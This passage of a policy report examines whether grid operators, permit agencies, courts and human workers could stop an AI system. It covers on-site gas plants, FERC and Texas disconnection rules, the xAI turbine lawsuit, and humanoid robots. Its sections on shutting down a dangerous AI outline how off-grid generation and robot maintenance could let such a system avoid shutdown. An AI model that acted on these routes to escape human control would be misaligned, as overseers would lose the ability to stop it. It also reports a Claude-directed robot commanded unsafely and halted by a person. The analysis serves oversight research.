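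But on-site gas is growing quickly. Operating capacity nearly doubled between June and October, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). Over the same months, Anthropic went from an insignificant buyer to one of the largest.

| Developer and source | In operation | Still to come (expected start) | Plant operator |
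|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Louisiana gas | None | Ten plants, the first three with 2.3 GW (from 2028) | Entergy |
| Google, reactor upgrades | None | 890 MW | Constellation |
| Meta, Vistra reactors | 2.2 GW | 0.4 GW of upgrades (2030s) | Vistra |
| Microsoft, Crane | None | 835 MW (2027) | Constellation |
| Google, Duane Arnold | None | 615 MW (2029) | NextEra |
| Google, Kairos reactors | None | 500 MW (2030 to 2035) | Kairos |
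| Amazon, X-energy reactors | None | 320 MW at first (2030s) | Energy Northwest |
| Meta, TerraPower and Oklo reactors | None | About 4 GW (2030 to 2035) | TerraPower or a partner; Oklo |
| Microsoft, Helion fusion | None | 50 MW (2028) | Helion |
| OpenAI, Abilene gas | 360 MW | About 0.8 GW, inferred from orders | Crusoe |
| OpenAI, Shackelford gas | None reported | 2.6 GW | VoltaGrid |
| Anthropic, gas generators | None reported | 1.7 GW | Not disclosed |
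| Alphabet, Intersect projects | None confirmed | 640 MW (June 2026) and over 1 GW | Intersect |

Vistra's reactors are the only ones in the table already running, and they supplied the grid for decades before Meta's contract. So far, only gas has given a developer much new power at its own site.

### What a one-gigawatt site still needs from others

Suppose a developer owns the gas turbines at a site that needs one gigawatt around the clock. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI follows Elon Musk's lead*, the GE Vernova model that Crusoe ordered produces 34 megawatts, so 29 of them produce 986 megawatts. That is slightly less than the site needs, so the developer must have 30 turbines, all running constantly.

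Turbines break down and need servicing. Suppose a site needs 30 turbines, and each is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 are working at a given moment is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. With five spares, the chance that at least 30 of the 35 are working rises to 99.3 percent, but the site would still run short for about 64 hours a year. A grid spreads this risk over hundreds of plants, so a developer that leaves the grid has to buy spares, cut its computing when turbines fail, or do both.

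Fuel is a more constant dependency, because a developer that owns its turbines still relies on a pipeline company from hour to hour. Turbines of this kind turn roughly 37 percent of the energy in gas into electricity, so to generate 1 gigawatt the site needs about 2.7 gigawatts of heat, or about 65 million kilowatt-hours a day. A cubic meter of natural gas contains about 10.6 kilowatt-hours, so the site burns about 6.1 million cubic meters a day. A data center is unlikely to store much of that. If the turbines could burn diesel instead, they would need about 6.5 million liters a day, or roughly 200 tanker trucks.

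It also depends on the turbine's maker. If each machine needs a major overhaul after 25,000 hours, a typical interval for turbines derived from jet engines, 30 turbines running continuously need ten or eleven overhauls a year, and the maker or a specialist firm usually does them. Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* reports that large power companies are getting more calls from data center developers whose turbines have failed and who have no maintenance experts. It also reports that Anthropic included fuel prices and pipeline constraints among the risks in its filing for a stock market listing.

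Combined-cycle turbines, which utilities prefer, are more efficient and would need less gas. But waiting times for them have reached seven years, which is partly why Crusoe bought the jet-engine type, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Solar panels need no pipeline, but after dark, batteries the size of Quantum's could power a one-gigawatt site for only 78 minutes.

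A grid connection would solve most of the backup problem, and BloombergNEF finds that developers intend to rely on many on-site gas plants only until they get one. It also warns that the plants may keep running afterward because they will be cheap to operate once built. The site would then have two sources of power, so no single supplier could shut it down completely. At Abilene, the 360 megawatts of turbines that Crusoe has finished could power 30 percent of the planned campus if the Texas grid cut it off.

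## What utilities, grid operators and permit authorities can see and stop

A data center that takes power from the grid needs a connection from a utility, and one that burns gas on site needs an air permit. Both usually need a local government's permission to build. The table shows how a large US data center moves through these approvals.

| Approval | Who decides | What the developer discloses | Grounds for refusal or delay | Usual time |
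|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Utility, with the grid operator | Location, peak demand, electrical behavior | The grid cannot carry the load safely | Months of study, often years of construction |
| Tariff or supply contract | Utility and state utility commission | Expected demand, finances | Unmet payment terms, unfair costs for other customers | Months |
| Curtailment terms | Utility, grid operator or state | Backup generators, load it can shed | Refusal of mandatory terms | Settled along with the connection |
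| Air permit | State or local air agency | Turbines, fuel, hours, possible emissions | Weak pollution controls, breach of air quality limits | Up to a year for a large source |
| Zoning | City or county | Site plan, noise, often water use | Conflict with land-use rules or, for a rezoning, broader public interests | Months to more than a year |

### What each approval involves

A utility first studies what the new load would do to its lines and transformers. On the PJM grid, data center companies file requests to connect with the local owner of the transmission lines. Each owner has its own study process, and PJM's rulebook has no study requirements specific to large users, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity.

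Utilities also have good reason to ask how fast a data center's power consumption can change. In July 2024, a faulty line in northern Virginia caused dozens of data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand in under two minutes. Sudden drops like this push up voltage and can damage equipment. A utility meters only a site's total consumption, so it sees much less detail than an operator that can measure each rack.

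A utility generally has to serve every customer in its territory that accepts its tariff, and it may not discriminate unduly between them. It can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay, tampers with equipment or endangers the electrical system. If it refused to serve a data center because of the AI model running there, the developer could complain to the state utility commission and would probably win.

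Some grids offer a faster connection to users that accept curtailment, an agreement or order to cut consumption. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC approved a conditional service of this kind in June 2026 for the Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across much of the Great Plains.

The Clean Air Act requires a permit before anyone builds a major source of pollution. The air agency can refuse if the applicant doesn't plan to use the best available pollution controls, or if the plant would push local air past a national limit. The agency has a year to decide once the application is complete.

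Local governments have the most discretion. If the land is already zoned for data centers, officials may only check the plans against the code, but a rezoning or annexation is a political decision. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed campus called Project Blue. County officials had earlier signed an agreement not to name the intended user. The developer switched to a design that needs less water and continued the project outside the city limits.

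Voters can also reject new data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states considered 41 local measures to restrict data center construction, according to a CNBC count relayed in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and sided against data centers in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Such measures can keep a developer out of a town, but they do little about data centers already running.

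### The federal dispute over large users

Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales between power companies. States regulate retail sales to final customers and decide where power plants may be built. According to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, FERC affirmed that the states' authority over these matters is exclusive. A data center falls under both federal and state regulation because it buys power at retail but draws it over interstate lines.

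This problem is most severe at PJM, which expected peak demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 of those gigawatts. Its independent market monitor asked FERC to establish that PJM may turn away large users it can't serve reliably. FERC denied the complaint, as RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports. According to a summary in NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM LL Complaint* (2026), FERC ruled on procedural grounds and called its decision "unrelated to the gravity of the issues". PJM therefore still had no clear authority to refuse these users.

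On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their rules for large electricity users or propose new ones within 60 days. The orders cover how operators study connection requests, who pays for new lines, and what service to offer users that can reduce their demand. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts at one site, among other conditions. FERC aimed to connect large users faster without raising other customers' bills or making the grid less reliable. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

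PJM planned to let new large users, such as data centers, connect without bringing their own new generating capacity, but they would face power cuts if PJM ran short, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. On October 9 FERC rejected most of the plan. It found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the decision leaves the issue largely to the states.

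Even if FERC had approved the plan, PJM could have used it only during an electricity shortage. But the dispute shows how hard it is to give an outside body the power to disconnect data centers, even for a conventional purpose like preventing blackouts.

The grid operators filed new proposals with FERC on November 16. PJM would study requests from large users and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other parties have 30 days to comment, so FERC is unlikely to rule before mid-December.

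Regulators may at least learn more about which projects are real. In October the Energy Department urged PJM to track continuously whether backers bring each project into service, delay it, shrink it or cancel it (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wanted this information to charge the right customers for new power plants, but a public version would also show where large computing sites were about to open.

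### Amazon's data center at a nuclear plant

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has also refused to let a nuclear plant supply more power directly to a data center. In March 2024 Amazon bought a data center campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania from the plant's owner, Talen, for $650 million. Talen planned to supply the campus with up to 960 megawatts directly from the plant rather than through the public grid. The plant's connection agreement allowed 300 megawatts to be supplied this way, and PJM, the regional grid operator, asked FERC to raise the limit to 480.

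Two utility companies, Exelon and American Electric Power, argued that the data center would still benefit from the grid without paying for it, which could shift as much as $140 million a year in costs to other customers. On November 1, 2024, FERC rejected the amended agreement by two votes to one. The majority held that PJM had not justified the departures from its standard contract. In April 2025, FERC refused to reconsider.

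After FERC objected to the terms of one connection, Amazon and Talen announced a larger agreement on different terms in June 2025. It covers up to 1,920 megawatts through 2042. The electricity would travel over the grid, and Amazon would pay for transmission.

In December 2025, FERC told PJM to write general rules for data centers beside power plants. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes two new services for users that agree to limit what they take from the grid. Both require equipment that enforces the limit and separate meters for the data center and the power plant. PJM can therefore tell how much the data center consumes even when most of its power comes from the plant beside it.

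### Texas Senate Bill 6

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by ERCOT, which answers to the state's Public Utility Commission rather than to FERC on most matters. Texas could therefore settle for itself the question that PJM and FERC were disputing. Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025, comes closer than any other US law to giving outsiders a way to switch off data centers.

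Texas Senate Bill 6 covers electricity users that want at least 75 megawatts at one site, and the state's Public Utility Commission can lower that threshold. An applicant must pay at least $100,000 for the connection study, show that it controls the land, and describe its backup generators. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas, because developers often apply in several places for a project they intend to build once.

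Large users that connect after December 31, 2025 need equipment that allows remote disconnection during "firm load shed", when supply can't meet demand and ERCOT orders local utilities to cut off customers as a last resort to keep the grid from collapsing. ERCOT ordered up to 20,000 megawatts of such cuts in the winter storm of February 2021. The law exempts certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities.

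ERCOT can also act slightly earlier in an energy emergency. If a site's backup generators can meet at least half its demand but can't feed the grid, ERCOT may direct it to run them or cut its consumption.

Senate Bill 6 applies to a site with its own generation only through its grid connection, so an order from ERCOT would not stop the gas turbines at OpenAI's Abilene campus. The campus was also taking grid power before 2026, so at least part of its connection probably falls outside the remote disconnection rule.

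The law has separate provisions for a large user, such as a data center, that moves in beside an existing power plant and takes its output directly. The commission has 180 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions. It can require the user to cut its demand in an emergency so that the plant can supply the public.

A campus with no grid connection, such as the one OpenAI plans in Shackelford County, avoids all of this.

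### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

An off-grid data center that burns gas still needs an air permit. Elon Musk's xAI has tested how much a developer can do without one.

xAI opened its first Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, before the local utility could supply all the power it wanted, and brought in gas turbines on trailers. In January 2025 it applied for a permit to run 15 of them. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local groups, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines with a combined capacity of about 420 megawatts. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 were running. The center then commissioned thermal images, in which at least 33 were giving off heat.

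County health officials had considered turbines exempt from permits if they stayed for less than a year. On July 2, 2025, they approved 15 xAI turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. xAI had begun removing others as grid power arrived.

xAI then repeated the approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2. Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

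The legal theory relies on the Clean Air Act's distinction between stationary sources, such as power plants, and vehicles and portable machines. A bulldozer, for example, doesn't need a construction permit each time it moves to a new site. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that rejected this reading for turbines but set looser emission limits for those that stay up to 24 months. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* shows thermal drone footage of unpermitted turbines still running in Southaven nearly two weeks later.

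The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private parties enforce the law after giving notice. Its complaint describes 27 turbines, installed between August and December 2025, with a total capacity of at least 495 megawatts. They could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a plant of this kind usually needs a major construction permit.

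By then Mississippi had approved a larger plant on the site. The state issued the permit on March 10, according to an NAACP (2026) statement condemning it. The permit covered 41 turbines, separate from the trailer-mounted ones in the lawsuit. In May the plaintiffs asked the judge to shut down the unpermitted turbines while the case went on. They pointed out that each weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). By mid-May the number of turbines had grown to 57, according to a WIRED count cited in Gizmodo's *Under Trump, DOJ Moves to Intervene in NAACP Lawsuit*.

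On June 15 the Justice Department sided with xAI, asking to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that shutting off the turbines would harm national security because they power Grok, the xAI model the Pentagon says it depends on (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*). On October 19 Judge Debra Brown let the government join but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026).

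On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She found that the NAACP has the right to sue, that such suits are constitutional, and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan. The state regulator's assurance to xAI did not bind the court. Brown has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, and no court seems to have ordered the turbines shut off.

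The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost xAI up to about $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. The turbines' 495 megawatts of capacity would cost about $1 billion at the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay for its generators, so the penalty could be a minor expense or more than the price of the equipment.

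Outsiders found out what xAI was doing, and a court has sided with them so far, but xAI has been able to use the turbines for more than a year while the case proceeds. Judging by the Justice Department's argument, the federal government might also oppose an attempt to stop a dangerous AI system by cutting its power if the military relied on that system.

### Exemptions for suppliers that stay off the grid

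In most states, a company that sells electricity to others counts as a public utility. The state commission then regulates its prices and may keep it out of another utility's territory. Some legislatures have lifted these rules for private systems. New Hampshire's House Bill 672, passed in 2025, exempts suppliers from utility regulation if they stay disconnected from the grid. Utah's Senate Bill 132, also from 2025, lets private suppliers serve very large new users through closed systems under certain conditions.

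West Virginia went further with House Bill 2014, also in 2025. The law lets data centers get power from private "microgrids" instead of a utility, at prices the state commission does not set, and it bars cities and counties from applying their zoning and noise rules to certified projects.

In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the DATA Act, a bill that would exempt fully off-grid suppliers from regulation under the Federal Power Act. It does not appear to have passed.

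Supporters of these laws argue that utility regulation exists to protect captive customers and a shared grid, and that a private plant serving one willing buyer affects neither. This is a reasonable argument about prices and blackouts. None of the laws exempts a gas plant from the Clean Air Act, so the air agency becomes the main outside body a developer still has to satisfy. A developer that uses solar panels and batteries instead might not need an air permit either.

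### What permits reveal to the public

Permit files also help outside observers who have no power to stop a project. Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centers by combining satellite images with permits and company announcements. Its analysts identify the cooling equipment on and around each building and estimate how much heat it can remove. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the analysts can then estimate the site's power and, from that, the number of chips inside.

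An air permit allows a similar estimate before construction is finished. The permit for OpenAI's Shackelford campus covers 2.582 gigawatts of gas engines. The engines could power at most about 2.1 million of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips, at 1.25 kilowatts per chip. The true number would be lower because some engines are spares and cooling also needs power.

These estimates work equally well for chips that a developer designs itself. The developer can avoid leaving sales records with Nvidia, but it can't easily hide a campus that gives off gigawatts of heat. Regulators could therefore use public records as a rough check on a chip registry. But the records show almost nothing about what the chips compute, and images may be weeks or months old.

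Developers can also keep parts of a permit application secret. In 2025 Fundamental Data applied for an air permit for a gas plant in Tucker County, West Virginia. It blacked out much of the technical detail, and the state accepted the redactions as trade secrets.

### Authority to act against an unsafe AI system

None of these bodies has clear authority to refuse or disconnect a data center because the AI system inside is unsafe. Utilities and grid operators judge reliability and cost, air agencies judge emissions, and local governments judge land use. A city council comes closest, since it can turn down a rezoning for broad reasons. But it decides before the building exists, when nobody knows which models will run there, and it usually can't revoke permission for a lawful use already under way.

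Federal emergency powers are also poorly suited to stopping a data center's computing. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power plants to run and grids to connect during a shortage. In January 2026, the Energy Department used it during a winter storm to let grid operators call on data centers' backup generators. The section deals with supplying electricity and doesn't plainly allow the secretary to cut off a customer because of what it computes.

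Under Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, if the president declares a grid security emergency, the energy secretary can order whatever is necessary to protect the most important parts of the grid for up to 15 days. The definition of an emergency includes malicious electronic attacks, so if an AI system were attacking the grid, the secretary might be able to order a utility to disconnect the data center running it. An attack by an AI system on hospitals or banks would not qualify unless it also threatened the grid.

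A governor could try to order a shutdown under general emergency powers, and a court could order one if someone proved that an AI system was causing unlawful harm. A utility would probably obey such an order, because it can cut the power and has little reason to defend its customer. The system might not stop immediately, since most data centers have backup power.

When a developer leaves the grid, officials lose a supplier that would probably have obeyed an order to cut the site's power. They also lose the meter that recorded its electricity use and the engineers who studied the site. They could still send the order to the company that runs the generators, but that company may be the developer itself.

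When a campus generates its own power, lawmakers also lose an existing disconnection system that they could have extended to AI. Texas has already decided who orders a large user disconnected and who carries out the order, and it requires the necessary equipment at new sites. The legislature could add dangerous AI activity to the permitted grounds for disconnection with a short amendment. For a campus with its own generators, it would first have to create a way to cut the power and find someone independent to operate it.

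## Robots and the human workers they could replace

A developer that owns its chips, data centers and generators still needs technicians and operators to keep them working. Any of these workers can refuse an instruction, resign, or tell an outsider what they have seen. A robot doing the same job would do none of this unless its maker designed it to.

Robots cannot yet do most of this work. Developers' involvement in robotics ranges from minority stakes to Tesla's production line in Fremont, California. Nearly all of the humanoid robots are still in testing.

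### Who is building robots

Google DeepMind makes models that control other companies' robots. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) lists Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots as partners. Google also owns part of Apptronik, a Texas company that makes a humanoid robot called Apollo. Google took part in Apptronik's funding rounds in February 2025 and February 2026, according to Sacra's *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership*. The second round raised $520 million in total.

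OpenAI has now closed two robotics teams. In 2019 its robot hand solved a Rubik's Cube, but the company later dissolved the team because it had too little training data (虎嗅, *OpenAI 重新造机器人*, 2026). OpenAI then invested in two humanoid makers, 1X and Figure, and Figure ended their collaboration in 2025. OpenAI announced a new team around the start of June 2026, and by September it was advertising 27 robotics jobs, including one for a gear designer. In October Sam Altman said a humanoid's "brain" was harder to create than its body (Parvez, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot*, 2026). A month later OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its researchers to other groups (Shao, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, 2026). It does not seem to have given up on hardware. *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* (宋, 2026) reports that the hardware staff went to the applications division and that OpenAI still plans to show its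 own robot in 2027.

Meta formed a humanoid robotics team in February 2025. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, has said the company wants to license robot software to other manufacturers, much as Google licenses Android to phone makers.

Tesla, whose chief executive Elon Musk also runs xAI, builds a humanoid robot called Optimus. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*, relays a report in The Information that Tesla made several hundred a week in August 2026, about ten times its second-quarter rate. Tesla uses most of them for testing and data collection. The few that work in its factories do specific programmed tasks in supervised areas. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reports that Tesla has installed most of a line that could build a million robots a year, but that Musk expects to take a year or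 longer to reach that rate.

Tesla has no outside customers for Optimus yet. In October Musk said deliveries would start around the end of 2027, and that the hands, durability and AI all needed more work first (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Tesla also plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks to generate training data. Building that many at 500 a week would take 20 to 40 weeks.

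Amazon has by far the most robots in regular use. It said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Most are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves or carts over prepared floors. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that, according to internal documents, Amazon's robotics team expected automation to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027. Amazon said the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy.

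| Company | Involvement | Latest reported scale | Type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Models for others' robots, stake in Apptronik | Pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants | Proof of concept |
| OpenAI | In-house team, disbanded November 2026; investments in 1X and Figure | No robot shown yet | Research |
| Meta | In-house team | Not disclosed | Research |
| Tesla | Own humanoid | Several hundred built a week | Mostly testing |
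| Amazon | Own warehouse robots, stake in Agility Robotics | More than 1 million | Daily operations |

Humanoid robots have done very little paid work. Agility Robotics, in which Amazon has invested, said in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO. GXO had begun paying for the robots about 17 months earlier, so they averaged roughly 200 bins a day. One person moving a bin every 30 seconds could move that many in less than two hours.

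These arrangements differ in how many outsiders could intervene. When a Google model controls an Apollo robot at a Mercedes plant, the robot could be stopped by either Apptronik, which built it, or Mercedes, which runs the site. When an Optimus works in a Tesla factory, Tesla owns the model, the robot and the site.

### How a model controls a robot

Many humanoids use two AI models, one to plan tasks and one to control movement, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. For example, someone might ask the humanoid Apollo to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf. The planning model uses the request and images from the robot's cameras to break the job into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.

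At each step, a vision-language-action model takes the instruction and the latest images and produces motor commands, usually target angles for the robot's joints over the next fraction of a second. Google's 2025 technical report on the first Gemini Robotics model gives a delay of about 250 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and a rate of 50 commands a second. The model therefore has to produce at least a dozen commands at a time, or the robot would pause while it waited for more.

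A simpler program then moves each joint toward its target, often checking the angle hundreds of times a second. A common rule is:

torque = stiffness × (target angle − actual angle) − damping × joint speed

Torque is turning force. If an elbow lags its target by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) and the stiffness is 100 newton-meters per radian, the first term is 5 newton-meters, about enough to hold a one-kilogram weight half a meter from the joint. The second term slows the joint so it does not overshoot.

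The robot also corrects itself at two slower levels. The action model receives new images several times a second, so it can adjust the robot's reach if the can slides. The planning model checks whether each step has succeeded and can make the robot try again. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics 2 can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

Robots do worst when a task depends on touch. A camera can't show how hard a finger is pressing, and by the time the action model detects a part slipping, the robot may have dropped it. Huxiu (虎嗅) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 succeeded only 10 percent of the time on a puzzle task that required precise contact and force control. Hands are also hard to build. Musk said Optimus's fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but durable enough to survive constant wear, since they can't heal as skin does.

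The location of a robot's model affects who can stop the robot. If the model runs in a data center, cutting the connection or shutting down the data center cuts off the robot's instructions. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* describes an action model that runs on the robot itself, for places with slow or no internet. To stop such a robot, someone would have to use its stop function, remove its battery or wait for the battery to run down.

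### Measured results from 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026 after testing it on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that it closed a toolbox lid in 93 percent of attempts, up from 0 percent for an earlier model, and moved a hanging cup to a table in 75 percent, up from 29 percent. Its success rate at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, a common household chore, rose from 0 to 52 percent, so it still failed nearly half the time.

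Google also tested the model on working Mercedes production lines in Hungary and Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Apollo robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration or the speed of the line. If the figure came from 50 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be between 87 and 99 percent. Even if the true rate were 96 percent, a robot that had to place 20 brackets would finish without a mistake only 44 percent of the time (0.96²⁰), assuming errors are independent.

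General-purpose models are also learning to control robots. According to 宋, Nvidia reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on RoboLab-120, a set of robot tasks, well ahead of a specialized control model. Astra achieved this score with OpenAI's Codex coding agent, and scored 66.3 percent without it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI dissolves robotics team and redistributes researchers* (2026) points out that the tests were simulations, so they did not involve worn gears or slipping fingers.

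Anthropic has no known plans to build robots, but it has measured how well its Claude models can operate one. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an August 2025 experiment with eight employees, none of them robotics experts. The company randomly split them into two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. It asked each team to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with the team's own program, and finally without human control.

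The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, where the other team got stuck until the organizers gave it a hint. But the other team was faster at some tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot. Neither robot fetched the ball on its own. With only two teams and one day of testing, the result could be largely due to who was on each team.

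During the experiment, the team with Claude told its robot to walk at one meter per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five meters away. An organizer grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything.

Anthropic repeated the experiment without the human teams (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, *Project Fetch*, 2026). A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt and approved commands, and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did the rest. Across three trials, the model took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds to finish the four tasks that both human teams had completed. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without Claude had taken 361.

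Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball toward the start, but with too little control. A more experienced researcher wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current models could do so with more time and supporting software.

Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, and Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general scaling. A developer's models can therefore become much better at controlling robots without the developer hiring a robotics team or buying a robot company. A regulator that tracked only developers' robotics programs could miss such gains.

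### Robots in chip plants, data centers and power plants

The machines already working in these places are mostly conventional automation, which repeats movements planned by engineers. In a modern chip factory, carriers on ceiling rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, so people rarely handle the wafers. TSMC still has more than 80,000 employees, many of whom maintain equipment, solve production problems or develop new processes. An AI system that took over the ceiling carriers could disrupt the factory, but it could not use them to repair a lithography machine.

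Robotic arms have fetched backup tapes in data centers for decades, and some operators also use mobile robots for patrols. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot can read gauges and look for overheating equipment, and power companies use it for similar inspections. People repair the faults it reports.

Nuclear operators use robots where radiation would harm people, usually under close human control. In November 2024, workers at Japan's wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant used a remote-controlled device to retrieve the first sample of melted fuel, weighing less than a gram, from a reactor.

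No developer seems to have announced robots that routinely replace failed accelerators. 虎嗅 suggests that OpenAI might first use its robots in places it controls, such as data centers. Data centers would be a sensible place to start because their racks are nearly identical and a developer could redesign them for robots. A robot could swap one of the 16 trays in a rack of OpenAI's Jalapeño chips for a spare, which is much easier than replacing a single chip. People would still have to deal with leaking coolant, damaged cables and broken robots. Robots that build and repair other robots are even further off.

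### Safety rules for robots

Robots have their own safety rules, mainly to protect people nearby. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts, one on the robot and one on its installation in a workplace. The International Organization for Standardization revised both in 2025. The standard requires emergency stops and sets conditions for robots that share space with people.

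One method is to stop the robot before a person can reach it. Leaving out some safety margins, the minimum distance is:

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot moves toward them at 1 meter per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to detect the person and another 0.4 seconds to stop, and it travels 0.2 meters while stopping. The total distance the two cover before the robot stops is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 1.1 meters.

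Cutting the power works for an arm bolted to the floor, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown should protect. An ISO committee is therefore writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The committee does not seem to have published it as of early December 2026, although Tesla is already producing humanoids.

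The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027. It requires manufacturers of machines whose behavior changes through learning to keep them within their defined task and movement space, ensure they can be corrected at all times, and record data on safety-related decisions. An independent body must assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The regulation also treats a company that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer, so a developer could not avoid it by keeping its robots in-house. In that respect it covers more than the checks on chips, several of which apply only when there is a sale or an export.

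The United States has no federal rule specifically for workplace robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on its machinery rules and on employers' general duty to protect workers from serious recognized hazards. One machinery rule requires technicians to cut off a machine's energy and lock the switch before servicing it. In an emergency, OSHA can ask a federal court to stop dangerous work. The maximum fine for a willful violation was $165,514 in 2025, a trivial amount for a company spending billions on data centers. Because OSHA exists to protect workers, it would have little to inspect at a fully automated site.

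None of these rules covers the purpose for which the controlling model uses a robot. A robot could keep a dangerous AI system running by replacing its failed chips, and still comply with every rule if it moved at a safe speed and stopped when someone pressed its stop button. The EU's limit on tasks comes closest, but the manufacturer defines the task, and defining it as "replace failed chips" would allow this.

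The emergency stop would still be useful if a robot's model behaved dangerously. Engineers usually put it on separate circuits that the model can't override, so it should work whatever the model does. But someone has to be there to press it or have a remote version. Gemini Robotics 2 can also bring a robot to a safe stop when a person comes too close. This helps prevent accidents, but it relies on a model to restrain the robot.

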